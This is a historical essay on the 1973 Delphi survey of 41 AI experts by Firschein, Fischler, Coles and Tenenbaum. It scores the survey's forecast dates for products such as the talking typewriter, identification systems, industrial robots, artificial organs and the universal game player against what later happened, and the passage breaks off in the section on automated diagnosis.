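# The 1973 Delphi Forecast of Artificial Intelligence by Firschein and Colleagues, and How It Fared

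## How the 1973 study was made

In 1973 four researchers in California published a survey in which 41 experts on artificial intelligence (AI) estimated when hypothetical products would first work and when they would go on sale. The products included a typewriter that takes dictation, a robot tutor and a machine that diagnoses illness. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described the survey in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, a paper for the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A shorter account for engineers, "Intelligent machines are on the way", followed in IEEE Spectrum (1974), the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The forecasts can now be checked one by one, because the products are specific and enough time has passed.

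All four authors worked in the field they were forecasting. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto. Firschein had experience in long-range forecasting and pattern recognition, and taught classes at San Jose State University on AI and its effects on society. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at the Stanford Research Institute's Artificial Intelligence Center, where Coles worked on problem-solving programs for a robot and Tenenbaum directed research on machine perception.

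Artificial intelligence was still mostly a laboratory science. According to IEEE Spectrum, robots could take apart and rebuild towers of blocks, thread bolts and assemble toys. Vision programs could identify the objects in a heap of blocks, or find a human face in a cluttered room. Chess programs played at class B, the level of a fair club player, and one checkers program played at master level. Speech systems could handle only a limited vocabulary and a small number of speakers. Factories already used robot arms such as the Unimate, but most of them had no vision.

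Until then, it was mostly science-fiction writers who had explored the subject of intelligent machines. The four authors thought engineers should take it up, because enough of the technology now existed for informed guesses and because engineers have more say than most people over which machines get built. A few mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure a person, and the authors proposed a review board, modeled on those in medicine, to suggest safety standards and legislation. Others at the conference shared their interest. It held three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI, which *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) called a "timely burst of attention".

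### The Delphi method

The authors collected the forecasts through a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees the group's answers and may revise their own. The method began in the late 1940s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Anonymity is meant to remove some of the pressures of a committee, where a fluent speaker can sway the others and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

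Gordon and Helmer (1964) used this procedure in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They first asked a panel to name inventions and scientific breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that each item would be achieved in each of a series of time intervals. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years, with half the panel earlier and half later, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. In the third round, they reported the state of opinion and asked those who disagreed for their reasons. In the fourth, they gave the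 panel a summary of those reasons and asked again for dates for the items still in dispute.

Answers can change a lot between rounds. The median date for widespread, socially accepted use of drugs that alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds. But the organisers had sharpened the wording between them and the panel's membership had changed, so Gordon and Helmer could not say confidently what had moved the median. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the experts learned from one another.

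### The questionnaire and the workshop

In the 1973 study, the authors first surveyed the areas of AI and invented products that progress in each might yield, then asked experts to judge the products. To draw up the list, the authors repeatedly examined existing capabilities and proposed products until they had 21 that satisfied them. They tried a draft of the questionnaire on colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute and on Delphi specialists at two nearby forecasting organisations, and changed both the questions and the products as a result.

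The panel of 41 included members of the International Joint Artificial Intelligence Council. Each expert spent about five hours answering all three rounds. For each product, the questionnaire asked when the expert expected a first working version (the prototype date) and when they expected the product to be on sale (the commercial date). It also asked how likely and how desirable the product's applications and social effects were. A talking typewriter, for example, might displace secretaries, and an identification system might help a government monitor its citizens. The authors recommended interviewing the experts after a round, because people say things in conversation that they do not write on a form. The conference paper also contains a table on human-level AI, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that this table appears to report a different poll.

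A workshop of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society also judged the 21 products, but its conclusions are not part of the Delphi results. Participants acted as consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had hired some of the best people in the field at considerable expense and had to choose its first product line. They considered whether each product was feasible, what the problems were, how the company might market it and how it would affect society. By consensus, they judged 13 of the products feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, or by the end of the 1980s.

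### The forecast dates

IEEE Spectrum describes what nine of those 13 products would do and gives a rounded prototype date for each from the Delphi study.

| Product | Full description, abridged | Prototype date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognises individuals, without human help, from voice prints, fingerprints or faces | Late 1970s |
| Voice-response order taker | Handles spoken questions about orders, looks up the catalogue, makes up the order and replies aloud | About 1980 |
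| Automatic diagnostician | Supplies medical diagnoses from biological tests and patients' answers, taking data directly from the patient | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspects and assembles products in a wide variety of factories, using vision and manipulation together | About 1980 |
| Universal game player | Plays chess, checkers, Kalah, Go, bridge, Scrabble and Monopoly from novice to master level, and learns a new game as a human opponent would | By 1980 |
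| Robot tutor | Teaches at close to the level of a human teacher, adapting the course to the student's spoken and bodily responses | Early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitors streams of incoming data, coordinates facts and draws inferences to reach new insights | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Types normal speech at the speed of talking, with an error rate as good as a human typist's | Mid-1980s |
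| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs while keeping the whole body in balance | Mid-1980s |

The magazine gives no dates for the other four products that the workshop thought feasible: an automated inquiry system, a personal biological model for monitoring a patient's body, an "insightful" weather analysis system, and a machine-animal symbiont, which would have used an animal's brain and visual system to augment a machine. It neither names nor dates the remaining eight products. It also omits the commercial dates and any measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether the panelists nearly agreed on "about 1980" or differed by decades.

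All nine dates fall within roughly a dozen years of the survey, and five of them within about seven. Those intervals are short given the unsolved problems that the same article lists. Firschein and colleagues explained that a computer cannot divide continuous speech into words unless it knows the structure of the language and often the meaning too. In their example, a car runs over a toy in a driveway, and a listener needs to know a good deal about cars, toys and driveways to tell which of them a later "it" refers to. Programs at the time had such knowledge only for small, specialised settings, but the talking typewriter would have to follow whatever an office worker dictated. Programs for logical deduction slowed down as the number of facts grew, because they could not ignore the irrelevant ones, and the automated intelligence system would have had to draw inferences from an unending supply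 of facts.

The authors were aware of "tendencies to overestimate near-future possibilities and to underestimate longer term prospects". They had consulted critics of AI, one of whom compared its researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. Their conference paper opens by stating that machines were still far from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. The early dates evidently reflect a belief that useful products could arrive without such complexity.

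### What the authors thought was wrong with their survey

Five hours was a lot to ask of busy people. Some of the experts objected to part or all of the Delphi approach but did not think it worth the effort to propose a better questionnaire, so they filled in this one half-heartedly. Readers of the results cannot tell those answers from considered ones.

The survey also asked respondents to rate their own expertise, so that the answers of people who knew a subject well would count for more. The authors found that real experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves. The ratings therefore bunched around "moderately expert", which gave novices' answers more weight and experts' answers less. The authors tried to calibrate the responses with a technique from Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Menlo Park, but conceded that there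 seemed to be no valid way round the difficulty. IEEE Spectrum does not show how far the calibration shifted any date.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

Three months before the magazine article appeared, RAND, which had invented the Delphi method, published a critique of it. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), written for the US Air Force, drew on about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on human subjects. Harold Sackman concluded that it met them poorly. He found that organisers had no systematic way of deciding who was an expert, and that in many cases the answers of experts and laypeople were indistinguishable. Vague questions produced ambiguous results. Supporters saw the feedback between rounds as the method's great merit, but Sackman thought it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".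 Above all, he considered the accuracy of a Delphi forecast suspect as long as nobody tied the questions to an independent, objective test. He recommended that companies and government agencies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound, though he allowed that it might have some value as an informal aid to thinking.

Sackman acknowledged that he had not read the whole literature or systematically compared Delphi with rival techniques such as trend extrapolation. He described his view that most Delphi results were probably unreliable as suggested, not proven.

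Olaf Helmer, co-author of the 1964 study, called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost wholly on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to responses in 1975. That year, Linstone and Turoff defended Delphi in their handbook, *The Delphi Method*, as a way of structuring communication to help a group deal with a complex problem. They regarded its design and use as more an art than a science. They also conceded a good deal, ending the book with a checklist of eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. Gordon and Helmer had already argued in 1964 that planners will rely on intuition about the distant future regardless, and that the objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of using intuition.

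This older defence is the better one for somebody who has to plan without a good theory, but it gives little reason to believe a particular date. The handbook's defence doesn't support particular dates either, because a study may well help a group to think and still give a date that is wrong by thirty years. The 1973 survey was open to several of Sackman's charges, most plainly the one about expertise, and Firschein and his colleagues had to define several of the products more precisely while the study was under way. In 1974, no forecast of the 1980s could meet Sackman's demand for an independent test, but such forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

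RAND's own 1964 forecasts came due earlier. Six panels totaling 82 people answered one or more questionnaires. Their median date for widespread automatic decision-making at management level was 1979, and for controlled fusion power 1986. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into a picture of 1984 with teaching machines in general use, automatic translation and a permanent base on the moon. Bauman's short retrospective for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), lists automated translation, oral contraceptives and artificial organs among the successes. One of the misses was an underestimate of population growth. The panel expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) does report overconfidence about technology. When contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast reviewed their predictions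 a few years later, the forecasts proved over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### A rule for scoring the forecasts

Bauman counts a forecast as a success if the product exists today, whether or not it arrived on time. By that standard, almost any forecast of a useful machine will eventually come true. The opposite mistake is to count a forecast as fulfilled by the first device that fits the product's name. A voice-response order taker for about 500 items was already possible in 1974, so judged by name alone, that forecast had come true by then.

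Scoring each product fairly therefore requires three dates: when the first system that fits the name appeared, when the first system that meets the full description appeared, and when the product came into ordinary commercial use. The prototype date should be compared with the second, because the experts were estimating when a machine with the stated abilities would first work. The third can be used to check the forecast of the workshop, whose participants were advising a company on what to sell and expected all nine products to be available by the end of the 1980s. Since the published dates are rounded, a difference of two or three years either way should not count as an error.

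## Forecasts for speech machines, identification, robots and artificial organs

For each of these five products, a device that fitted the name existed by the forecast date. Machines that met the full description came much later for three of them and still do not fully exist for the other two. The table gives the three dates that the scoring rule needs, though the full-description dates depend on how strictly one reads the 1973–74 wording.

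| Product | Forecast prototype date | First to fit the name | First to meet the full description | Ordinary commercial use | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | 1984 | 2016–17 | From 1997 | About 30 years |
| Voice-response order taker | About 1980 | By 1974 | Late 1990s | About 2000 | Nearly 20 years |
| Automatic identification system | Late 1970s | By 1974 | About 2003 | 1980s for police, 2010s for the public | About 25 years |
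| Industrial robot | About 1980 | 1973 | Only partly met | 1980s, for inspection and simple handling | More than 40 years |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | 1982 | Not met | 2004, for hearts | About 40 years so far |

### The talking typewriter

The typewriter had to keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. In 1974, according to IEEE Spectrum, a machine could reliably transcribe 50 to 100 arbitrary words, spoken one at a time. It could transcribe as many in continuous speech only if it had enough information about the subject to resolve ambiguities.

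Speech input was attractive because it was fast. Bill Woods of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman told a government workshop in November 1975 that people read aloud about four times as fast as an ordinary skilled typist types. Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) also record his explanation that the problem was hard because the sound of a sentence does not contain enough information to determine its words. In one experiment, people tried to label speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. Looking at a small stretch at a time, they got about 25% wrong, even though they could name several candidates. When they were allowed to search a computerised vocabulary for words that fitted their partial labels, and to use their sense of which words go together, they identified 96% of the words, and nearly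 all the remaining errors were confusions of "a" with "the".

A dictation machine therefore needs to know which words people are likely to say. Researchers in the 1970s supplied that knowledge by narrowing the task. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had asked a group of specialists whether they could, in three years, build a system that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers in noisy conditions. They declined and instead offered to build one in five years that understood 1,000 words, with an artificially restricted grammar if necessary.

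Harpy, a system from Carnegie-Mellon University, fulfilled that promise. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) reports that it handled connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and made 5% semantic errors, half the permitted rate, at $5 per sentence. But users could only ask it to retrieve documents. An earlier Carnegie-Mellon program, Hearsay-I, took spoken chess moves and used the position on the board to reject guesses that made no sense. Neither method would carry over to a typewriter that takes dictation, because someone dictating a letter can say almost anything.

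Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used a more general source of knowledge: counts of word sequences in large collections of text, from which it estimated which word was likely to come next. In 1984 the group demonstrated a system that recognised 5,000 words with about 95% accuracy, and by 1987 its successor, Tangora, recognised 20,000. This was a voice typewriter, and it arrived by the forecast date. But users had to train it to their own voice and pause after every word, so it did not transcribe normal speech. DragonDictate, which went on sale in 1990 for $9,000, had the same limitation. Continuous dictation went on sale in 1997 with Dragon NaturallySpeaking and IBM's ViaVoice.

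These products were fast enough, but much less accurate than a person. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reported that the best machines got about 7% of words wrong on newspaper sentences read aloud, compared with about 1% for human listeners. On telephone conversations, the machines got 43% of words wrong and people 4%.

Neural networks trained on thousands of hours of recorded speech closed most of that gap. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% on a standard set of telephone calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM's researchers objected that careful transcribers could do better, and measured their error rate at 5.1%. Microsoft matched that figure in August 2017. Speech machines therefore met the full description in 2016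 or 2017, about thirty years later than forecast.

One could defend an earlier date for a single speaker in a quiet office, the use most buyers of a talking typewriter would have had in mind. One could also defend a later date. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. By 2025 a leading open system, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, got fewer than 2% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks but about 10% on recorded meetings, which were among the uses considered in the 1974 article. Some systems also insert fluent sentences that nobody spoke, a mistake typists rarely make.

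The workshop's forecast of a product by the end of the 1980s was closer, since continuous-speech dictation was on sale eight years later.

The panel thought it very possible that talking typewriters would displace secretaries or change their work considerably. Many typing jobs did disappear, but mostly before dictation software worked well. Word processors and personal computers let managers type and correct their own letters. The effect of speech recognition is easier to see in medical transcription, where much of the job is now correcting a machine's draft.

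### The voice-response order taker

The order taker had an easier task, because the catalogue limits what a customer is likely to say. With 1974 technology, customers would have had to give code numbers if the catalogue had more than about 500 items. Replies were less of a problem, since one system on the market assembled sentences from a stored vocabulary of 16,000 words.

Harpy showed in 1976 that a computer could understand spoken requests about a fixed collection of things. But it worked with cooperative speakers at a good microphone, while an order taker has to understand any caller over a telephone line. Telephone lines cut off the higher frequencies that help distinguish consonants. As late as 1992, when AT&T began using speech recognition to route operator-assisted calls across the United States, the system recognized only five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card".

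Larger vocabularies followed within a few years. In tests that ARPA's successor, DARPA, ran in the early 1990s, people asked computers about airline flights in their own words. From 1996, customers of the stockbroker Charles Schwab could get a share price by saying the company's name, and brokers soon added spoken trading. The machine had to do the same things for shares as for merchandise, which were to understand which item the customer wanted, look it up, take the order and confirm it aloud. By that standard, a machine meeting the full description arrived in the late 1990s, nearly twenty years late, and ordinary commercial use followed almost at once.

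These systems led callers through a fixed series of questions. If "spoken questions" in the full description means free conversation, the date would fall in the 2020s, when restaurant chains began using language models to take drive-through orders. Automated ordering was still difficult then, and McDonald's ended a trial with IBM in 2024 after testing it at more than 100 restaurants.

Firschein and colleagues expected machines that took spoken orders to displace some workers, alter shopping habits and perhaps change the character of shops. Shopping habits did change, but mainly because people could see goods on a screen and click on them. Keypads and web pages were handling most of the order taker's job before speech recognition was good enough to do it. Online sales made up about 16% of American retail sales in 2024, and very few of those orders were spoken.

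### Automatic identification

The identification system had the earliest forecast date of the nine products, but the magazine reported that it was difficult to build one that could distinguish more than 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices.

The forecast's accuracy depends largely on whether the machine had to verify people or identify them. Verification compares a person with the stored record of who they claim to be, while identification searches everybody on file, and its chance of a false match grows with the size of the file. A verification device, the Identimat 2000, was already on sale in 1974 and checked the dimensions of people's hands. At about the same time, Texas Instruments was using voices to control entry to its computer centre. If the full description had required only verification, the forecast would have been right.

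But IEEE Spectrum wrote of "unique personal identification", and that took longer. Fingerprints came first, because a computer can reduce a print to a list of points where ridges end or divide, and these points hardly change during a person's life. Police forces were searching large fingerprint files by computer in the mid-1980s, but the computer only listed candidates, and a human examiner made the identification. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested systems that matched prints without an examiner. With four or more fingers, the best system recognised 99.9% of true matches while accepting one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The United States began checking foreign visitors' fingerprints at airports the next year. Unique personal identification can reasonably be dated to about 2003, roughly 25 years later than forecast.

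Faces were harder to recognize, since two pictures of one person in different light can differ more than pictures of two people. In NIST's tests, with the false-match rate held at one in 1,000, the best systems failed to match 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. Deep neural networks then made searches of very large files practical. In 2018 the best system failed on 0.2% of searches in a file of 12 million people, compared with 4% for the best system of 2014. Voice prints have become less secure, because software can now clone a voice from a short recording.

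The panel expected identification systems to be used to control access to secure areas and to secure business transactions. Both uses are now common, and hundreds of millions of people unlock a phone or approve a payment with a finger or a face. The article also reported concern that governments might use the systems to monitor individuals. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, described more specifically how a vision system could link images of people to written records about them, and how speech recognition could link tape recordings to such records.

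Governments have adopted the technology for this purpose. Chinese police use face recognition across large networks of street cameras. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found in 2021 that 20 of them used face recognition. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. Of the social effects forecast for these five products, this one matches events most closely, and it was caused by the machine the panel had in mind.

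### The industrial robot

In 1974, laboratories were already close to the eye–hand coordination that the industrial robot needed. General Motors had demonstrated a system that used a camera to line up a wheel with the studs on its hub, and a robot at the University of Edinburgh had assembled toys from a heap of parts in 1973. By about 1980, General Motors had Consight, which found castings on a moving conveyor and guided an arm to pick them up. The forecast date of 1980 was right or even a little late for eye–hand coordination.

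The robot forecast to inspect and assemble products did not reach the "wide variety" of factories predicted. Rosenberg wrote in 1988 that most robots still worked "essentially in the dark", repeating programmed movements in a workplace arranged to suit them. Sales of vision systems in the United States were only about $110 million in 1987. Most of those systems inspected products, so the inspection half of the forecast had come into use roughly on time. Inspection needs only a judgment about a picture taken from a fixed position under controlled light. Assembly also needs a hand that can feel whether a part has jammed, or cope with a cable that bends. Users understood this early, and participants at a National Bureau of Standards (NBS) workshop asked for simple vision in welding but for touch in assembly.

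Cost also held back robot vision. A factory that makes the same part for years can buy a fixture that holds the part in exactly the right place, and then use a robot without a camera. Vision is worth paying for when the product changes often, because rearranging the workplace for each change is expensive. Factories with changing products therefore had the most need for robots with cameras, but the robots were least capable there because variety makes the vision problem harder.

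Other forecasters made a similar mistake. A Delphi study by production engineers gave 1985 as the median date for full automation of manufacturing plants under a central computer, according to a 1975 paper quoted in *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020). The forecast was too optimistic about the date. It was also wrong about the design, because smaller computers were already taking over control of factories from mainframes in 1975, as Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, points out.

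Factories worldwide were using about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and many of them have cameras. People still do much of the final assembly of cars and electronics. When Tesla tried to automate more of its Model 3 line, production fell behind, and in 2018 Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake. Since then, robots that learn from demonstrations have begun to handle parts they were not specifically programmed for. These robots come closer to the forecast's full description than any before them, but more than forty years after the predicted date, no single type of robot inspects and assembles products across most kinds of factory.

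Firschein and colleagues warned that displaced production workers could become a serious economic and social problem. In July 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment (1982), which advised the US Congress, brought researchers, robot makers and users together to discuss what policy issues robots might raise. The best-known estimate of the effect on workers comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. It found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. This harmed places with many car factories, but it accounts for a small part of the overall loss of American manufacturing jobs. In Germany, which has more robots per worker, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new jobs in services offset the losses in manufacturing. The panel was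 right about displacement, but the robots that caused it were blind or nearly blind, unlike the machine the panel had described.

### Mobile machines and the review board

Firschein and his colleagues worried more about machines that move among people than about factory robots, which can be fenced off. They asked whether a designer should be free to build, without some review, autonomous devices that "navigate over city streets and in homes and offices". They considered it extremely hazardous for any machine to combine mobility, speed, strength and unpredictability, especially near children. They also asked who should decide whether the rules behind a machine's judgments were antisocial, and how anyone could validate those rules.

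Hans Moravec, who built some of the early mobile robots, wrote in *Robots That Rove* that programs for such robots are harder to get right than most, because the robot can wander the world until it encounters a combination of circumstances that makes its program fail. Testing on a closed course can't rule out such failures.

Firschein and his colleagues proposed a review board with members from the AI community and legal, political and other advisers as needed. No such board was created to oversee robots in general. Industry bodies wrote the standards for factory robots, and the first American standard appeared in 1986, seven years after a robot killed a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. The agencies that already regulated cars and taxis became responsible for driverless cars.

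Those agencies have powers that the proposed board lacked. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In October 2023 the department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-car company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Since July 2026 the state's police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The federal road safety agency makes companies report crashes and can require recalls, but it does not approve a car's driving software before the car goes on the road.

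American supervision therefore relies heavily on what happens after deployment, whereas Firschein and colleagues wanted review to come first. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to their idea because it requires the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle before use. The vehicle must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This is one answer to who decides what counts as acceptable judgment, though showing that a car meets the standard remains difficult for the reason Moravec gave.

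### Artificial organs and the other biological products

IEEE Spectrum described pacemakers with feedback control as a first step towards artificial organs that would keep the whole body in balance. In December 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted the Jarvik-7 artificial heart in Barney Clark, a retired dentist, who lived for 112 days attached by hoses to a large air compressor. The implant fits the forecast product's name and date. In 2004, American regulators approved a later version of the device for patients waiting for a transplant.

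Later artificial hearts come closer to the description. The French company Carmat's model, which received European approval in 2020, uses sensors to adjust blood flow to the patient's activity. In 2025 an Australian man left hospital with a BiVACOR heart, which has a single magnetically suspended rotor. He lived with it for more than 100 days before receiving a transplant. Machines outside the body can do the work of the lungs for weeks, and dialysis can do part of the kidneys' work for years. But about forty years after the forecast date, there is still no permanent mechanical replacement for the liver or lungs, or a set of artificial organs under common control.

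Computing was a small part of the difficulty of building artificial organs. The heart is a pump, which engineers know how to make, but blood tends to clot on artificial surfaces, and cables through the skin let in infection. The liver makes proteins, breaks down poisons and regulates the supply of sugar and fats, and only living cells can do most of this. The panelists were AI experts with no special knowledge of these obstacles.

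Firschein and colleagues foresaw arguments over when a mechanically augmented person is dead. The question reached the law, chiefly because of the ventilator. Under a model statute that most American states have adopted since 1981, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. A machine that keeps the blood moving therefore does not by itself keep a person legally alive. Firschein and colleagues thought it more doubtful that artificial organs would greatly extend human life, and so far these organs have not done so.

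Two of the products without published dates were also biological. One was the personal biological model for monitoring patients. At the time, Lockheed already made a belt that sent the wearer's body measurements to a distant console, and watches now measure heart rhythm and blood oxygen. Models of a particular patient exist for some organs. In 2014, American regulators cleared HeartFlow's software, which calculates blood flow in a patient's coronary arteries from a scan. A working model of a patient's whole body is still a research aim.

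The other was the machine–animal symbiont. In the 1950s, Iben Browning had already proposed a walking truck with a dog as its driver, as *“Dog-Mobile” Dog-controlled Walking Truck (Concept)* recounts. In a 1976 passage that Rosenberg quotes, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to computers "obscene" and "an attack on life itself". He did not name the 1973 survey there, but the proposal he described closely matches the survey's symbiont. Researchers have since let monkeys move robot arms through electrodes in their brains, mainly to develop aids for paralysed people. Nobody sells a machine that sees through an animal's eyes, and cameras with artificial neural networks have removed most of the reason to build one.

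## Forecasts for diagnosis, tutoring, games and automated reasoning

The other four products with published dates depended more on reasoning and conversation than on sensing or handling objects. All four came close to matching their full descriptions in 2025, because large language models supplied the part each had been missing.

| Product | Forecast prototype date | First to fit the name | First to meet the full description | Ordinary commercial use | Miss |
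|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal game player | By 1980 | About 1993 | About 2025, though not at proven master level in every game | 1998, with rules in a special code | About 45 years |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | By 1974 | 2025, in tests with actors | From 2018, for single diseases | About 45 years |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | By 1974 | About 2025, apart from reading bodily responses | 1998 for algebra, 2023 for conversation | More than 40 years |
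| Automated intelligence system | Early 1980s | Mid-1970s | 2025 | 1990s for card fraud, 2025 for general research | More than 40 years |

### The universal game player

The game-playing machine had to play seven games, from chess to Monopoly, at any level from novice to master, and to learn a new game as a human opponent would. Programs in 1974 already played champion-level checkers and dominoes, according to IEEE Spectrum, but a programmer had written each one for a single game after careful introspection about how people play it.

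Judged one game at a time, parts of the forecast were quite accurate. In 1983 Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, became the first computer to earn a master's rating, only three years after the forecast date. Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 is better known, but the description did not require play at that level. Maven was beating leading Scrabble players by 1998. Go took until 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from at each turn, and nobody had found a simple way to calculate who was ahead. In 2022 a program called NooK beat eight world champions at playing bridge hands, though the contest excluded bidding.

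None of these programs could play a second game. Barney Pell's Metagamer, finished in about 1993, could play any game in a family resembling chess once it was given the rules. Zillions of Games, a program for home computers that went on sale in 1998, did the same for a much wider range of board games. From 2005, researchers at Stanford University ran an annual competition in general game playing, in which programs were given the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before the match. The winners soon relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. In all these cases, a person first had to write the rules in a formal language, rather than explain them in ordinary language as people do when teaching a human opponent.

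AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, used one learning algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go. It trained a separate neural network for each game by playing tens of millions of games against itself. A person, by contrast, can start playing after a few minutes of explanation and a practice round.

Language models made something like that possible. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plays a few games at random and records them. A language model reads these records and the rules in ordinary English, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position and detects when the game is over. Automatic tests compare the program with the recorded games, and the model corrects the program's errors until every test passes or the budget runs out. Tree search then uses the program to choose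 moves.

Card games need an extra step because a player cannot see the whole position. The model writes a second program that guesses a sequence of hidden events, such as a deal of the cards. If replaying those events produces what the player saw, the guess is possible, though not necessarily likely.

The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the model could not have read about them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) later found a similar advantage in Connect Four, where programs written by a language model and combined with search beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. All the paper's experiments together cost about $2. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that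 search can begin as soon as the program is correct, with no training on the game. A program can pass every test and still be wrong about a rare situation that never came up in random play, a mistake human beginners also make.

Models are less reliable when they have to apply rules without writing a program. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports tests of four models on the formal rules of 35 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was completely right in 95% of the checkers tests and 55% of the chess tests, while Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model, was never completely right in either. Gemini did as well on a version of checkers with changed goals as on ordinary checkers, which suggests that it was not simply remembering the game. But it was never completely right on two versions with smaller boards.

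Whether the full description has been met depends on how much weight one gives to "master". Lehrach and colleagues compared their system with another AI model, not with human masters. A strong general player also needs different methods for different games, since the search that works for chess does badly at poker, where a player must avoid giving away hidden cards. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, still called general game playing "an enduring challenge". They had language models repeatedly rewrite the search procedure. The resulting procedures consistently ranked among the best when tested against 15 established ones in more than 400 game environments. The part of the forecast about learning a new game came true in about 2025, 45 years late.

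The authors expected people to use the machine mainly for recreation at home. They thought it might increase public interest in intellectual games but doubted it would draw people away from television. Chess did become more popular, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. However, its members mostly play one another rather than computers, and many took up chess because of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

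### The automatic diagnostician

In 1974, several programs already accepted symptoms, test results and a patient's history and returned a diagnosis. One, built by Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds, diagnosed acute abdominal pain in 304 patients and was right in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the most senior doctor involved. The forecast, however, was for a machine that took its data directly from patients and diagnosed more than one complaint.

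The best-known programs of the next decade were good at diagnosis but depended on doctors for their information. MYCIN, from Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. In a blinded comparison on ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, specialists found 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 43% to 63% for five members of the Stanford faculty. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine. ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1973* lists a paper by Harry Pople, one of INTERNIST-I's creators, at the same conference as the forecast. The paper was on abductive logic, or reasoning from findings to the causes that would explain them. In 1982 Pople and his colleagues reported that the program had found 25 of 43 diagnoses in difficult published cases, compared with 28 for the hospital doctors and 35 for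 the experts who discussed the cases.

Neither program entered routine use. A consultation could take half an hour of typing. A doctor also had to examine the patient first and decide which findings were worth entering, and this was much of the skill of diagnosis. Developers later built online symptom checkers that let patients enter their own symptoms, but when Semigran and colleagues (2015) tested 23 of them, the checkers put the right diagnosis first only 34% of the time.

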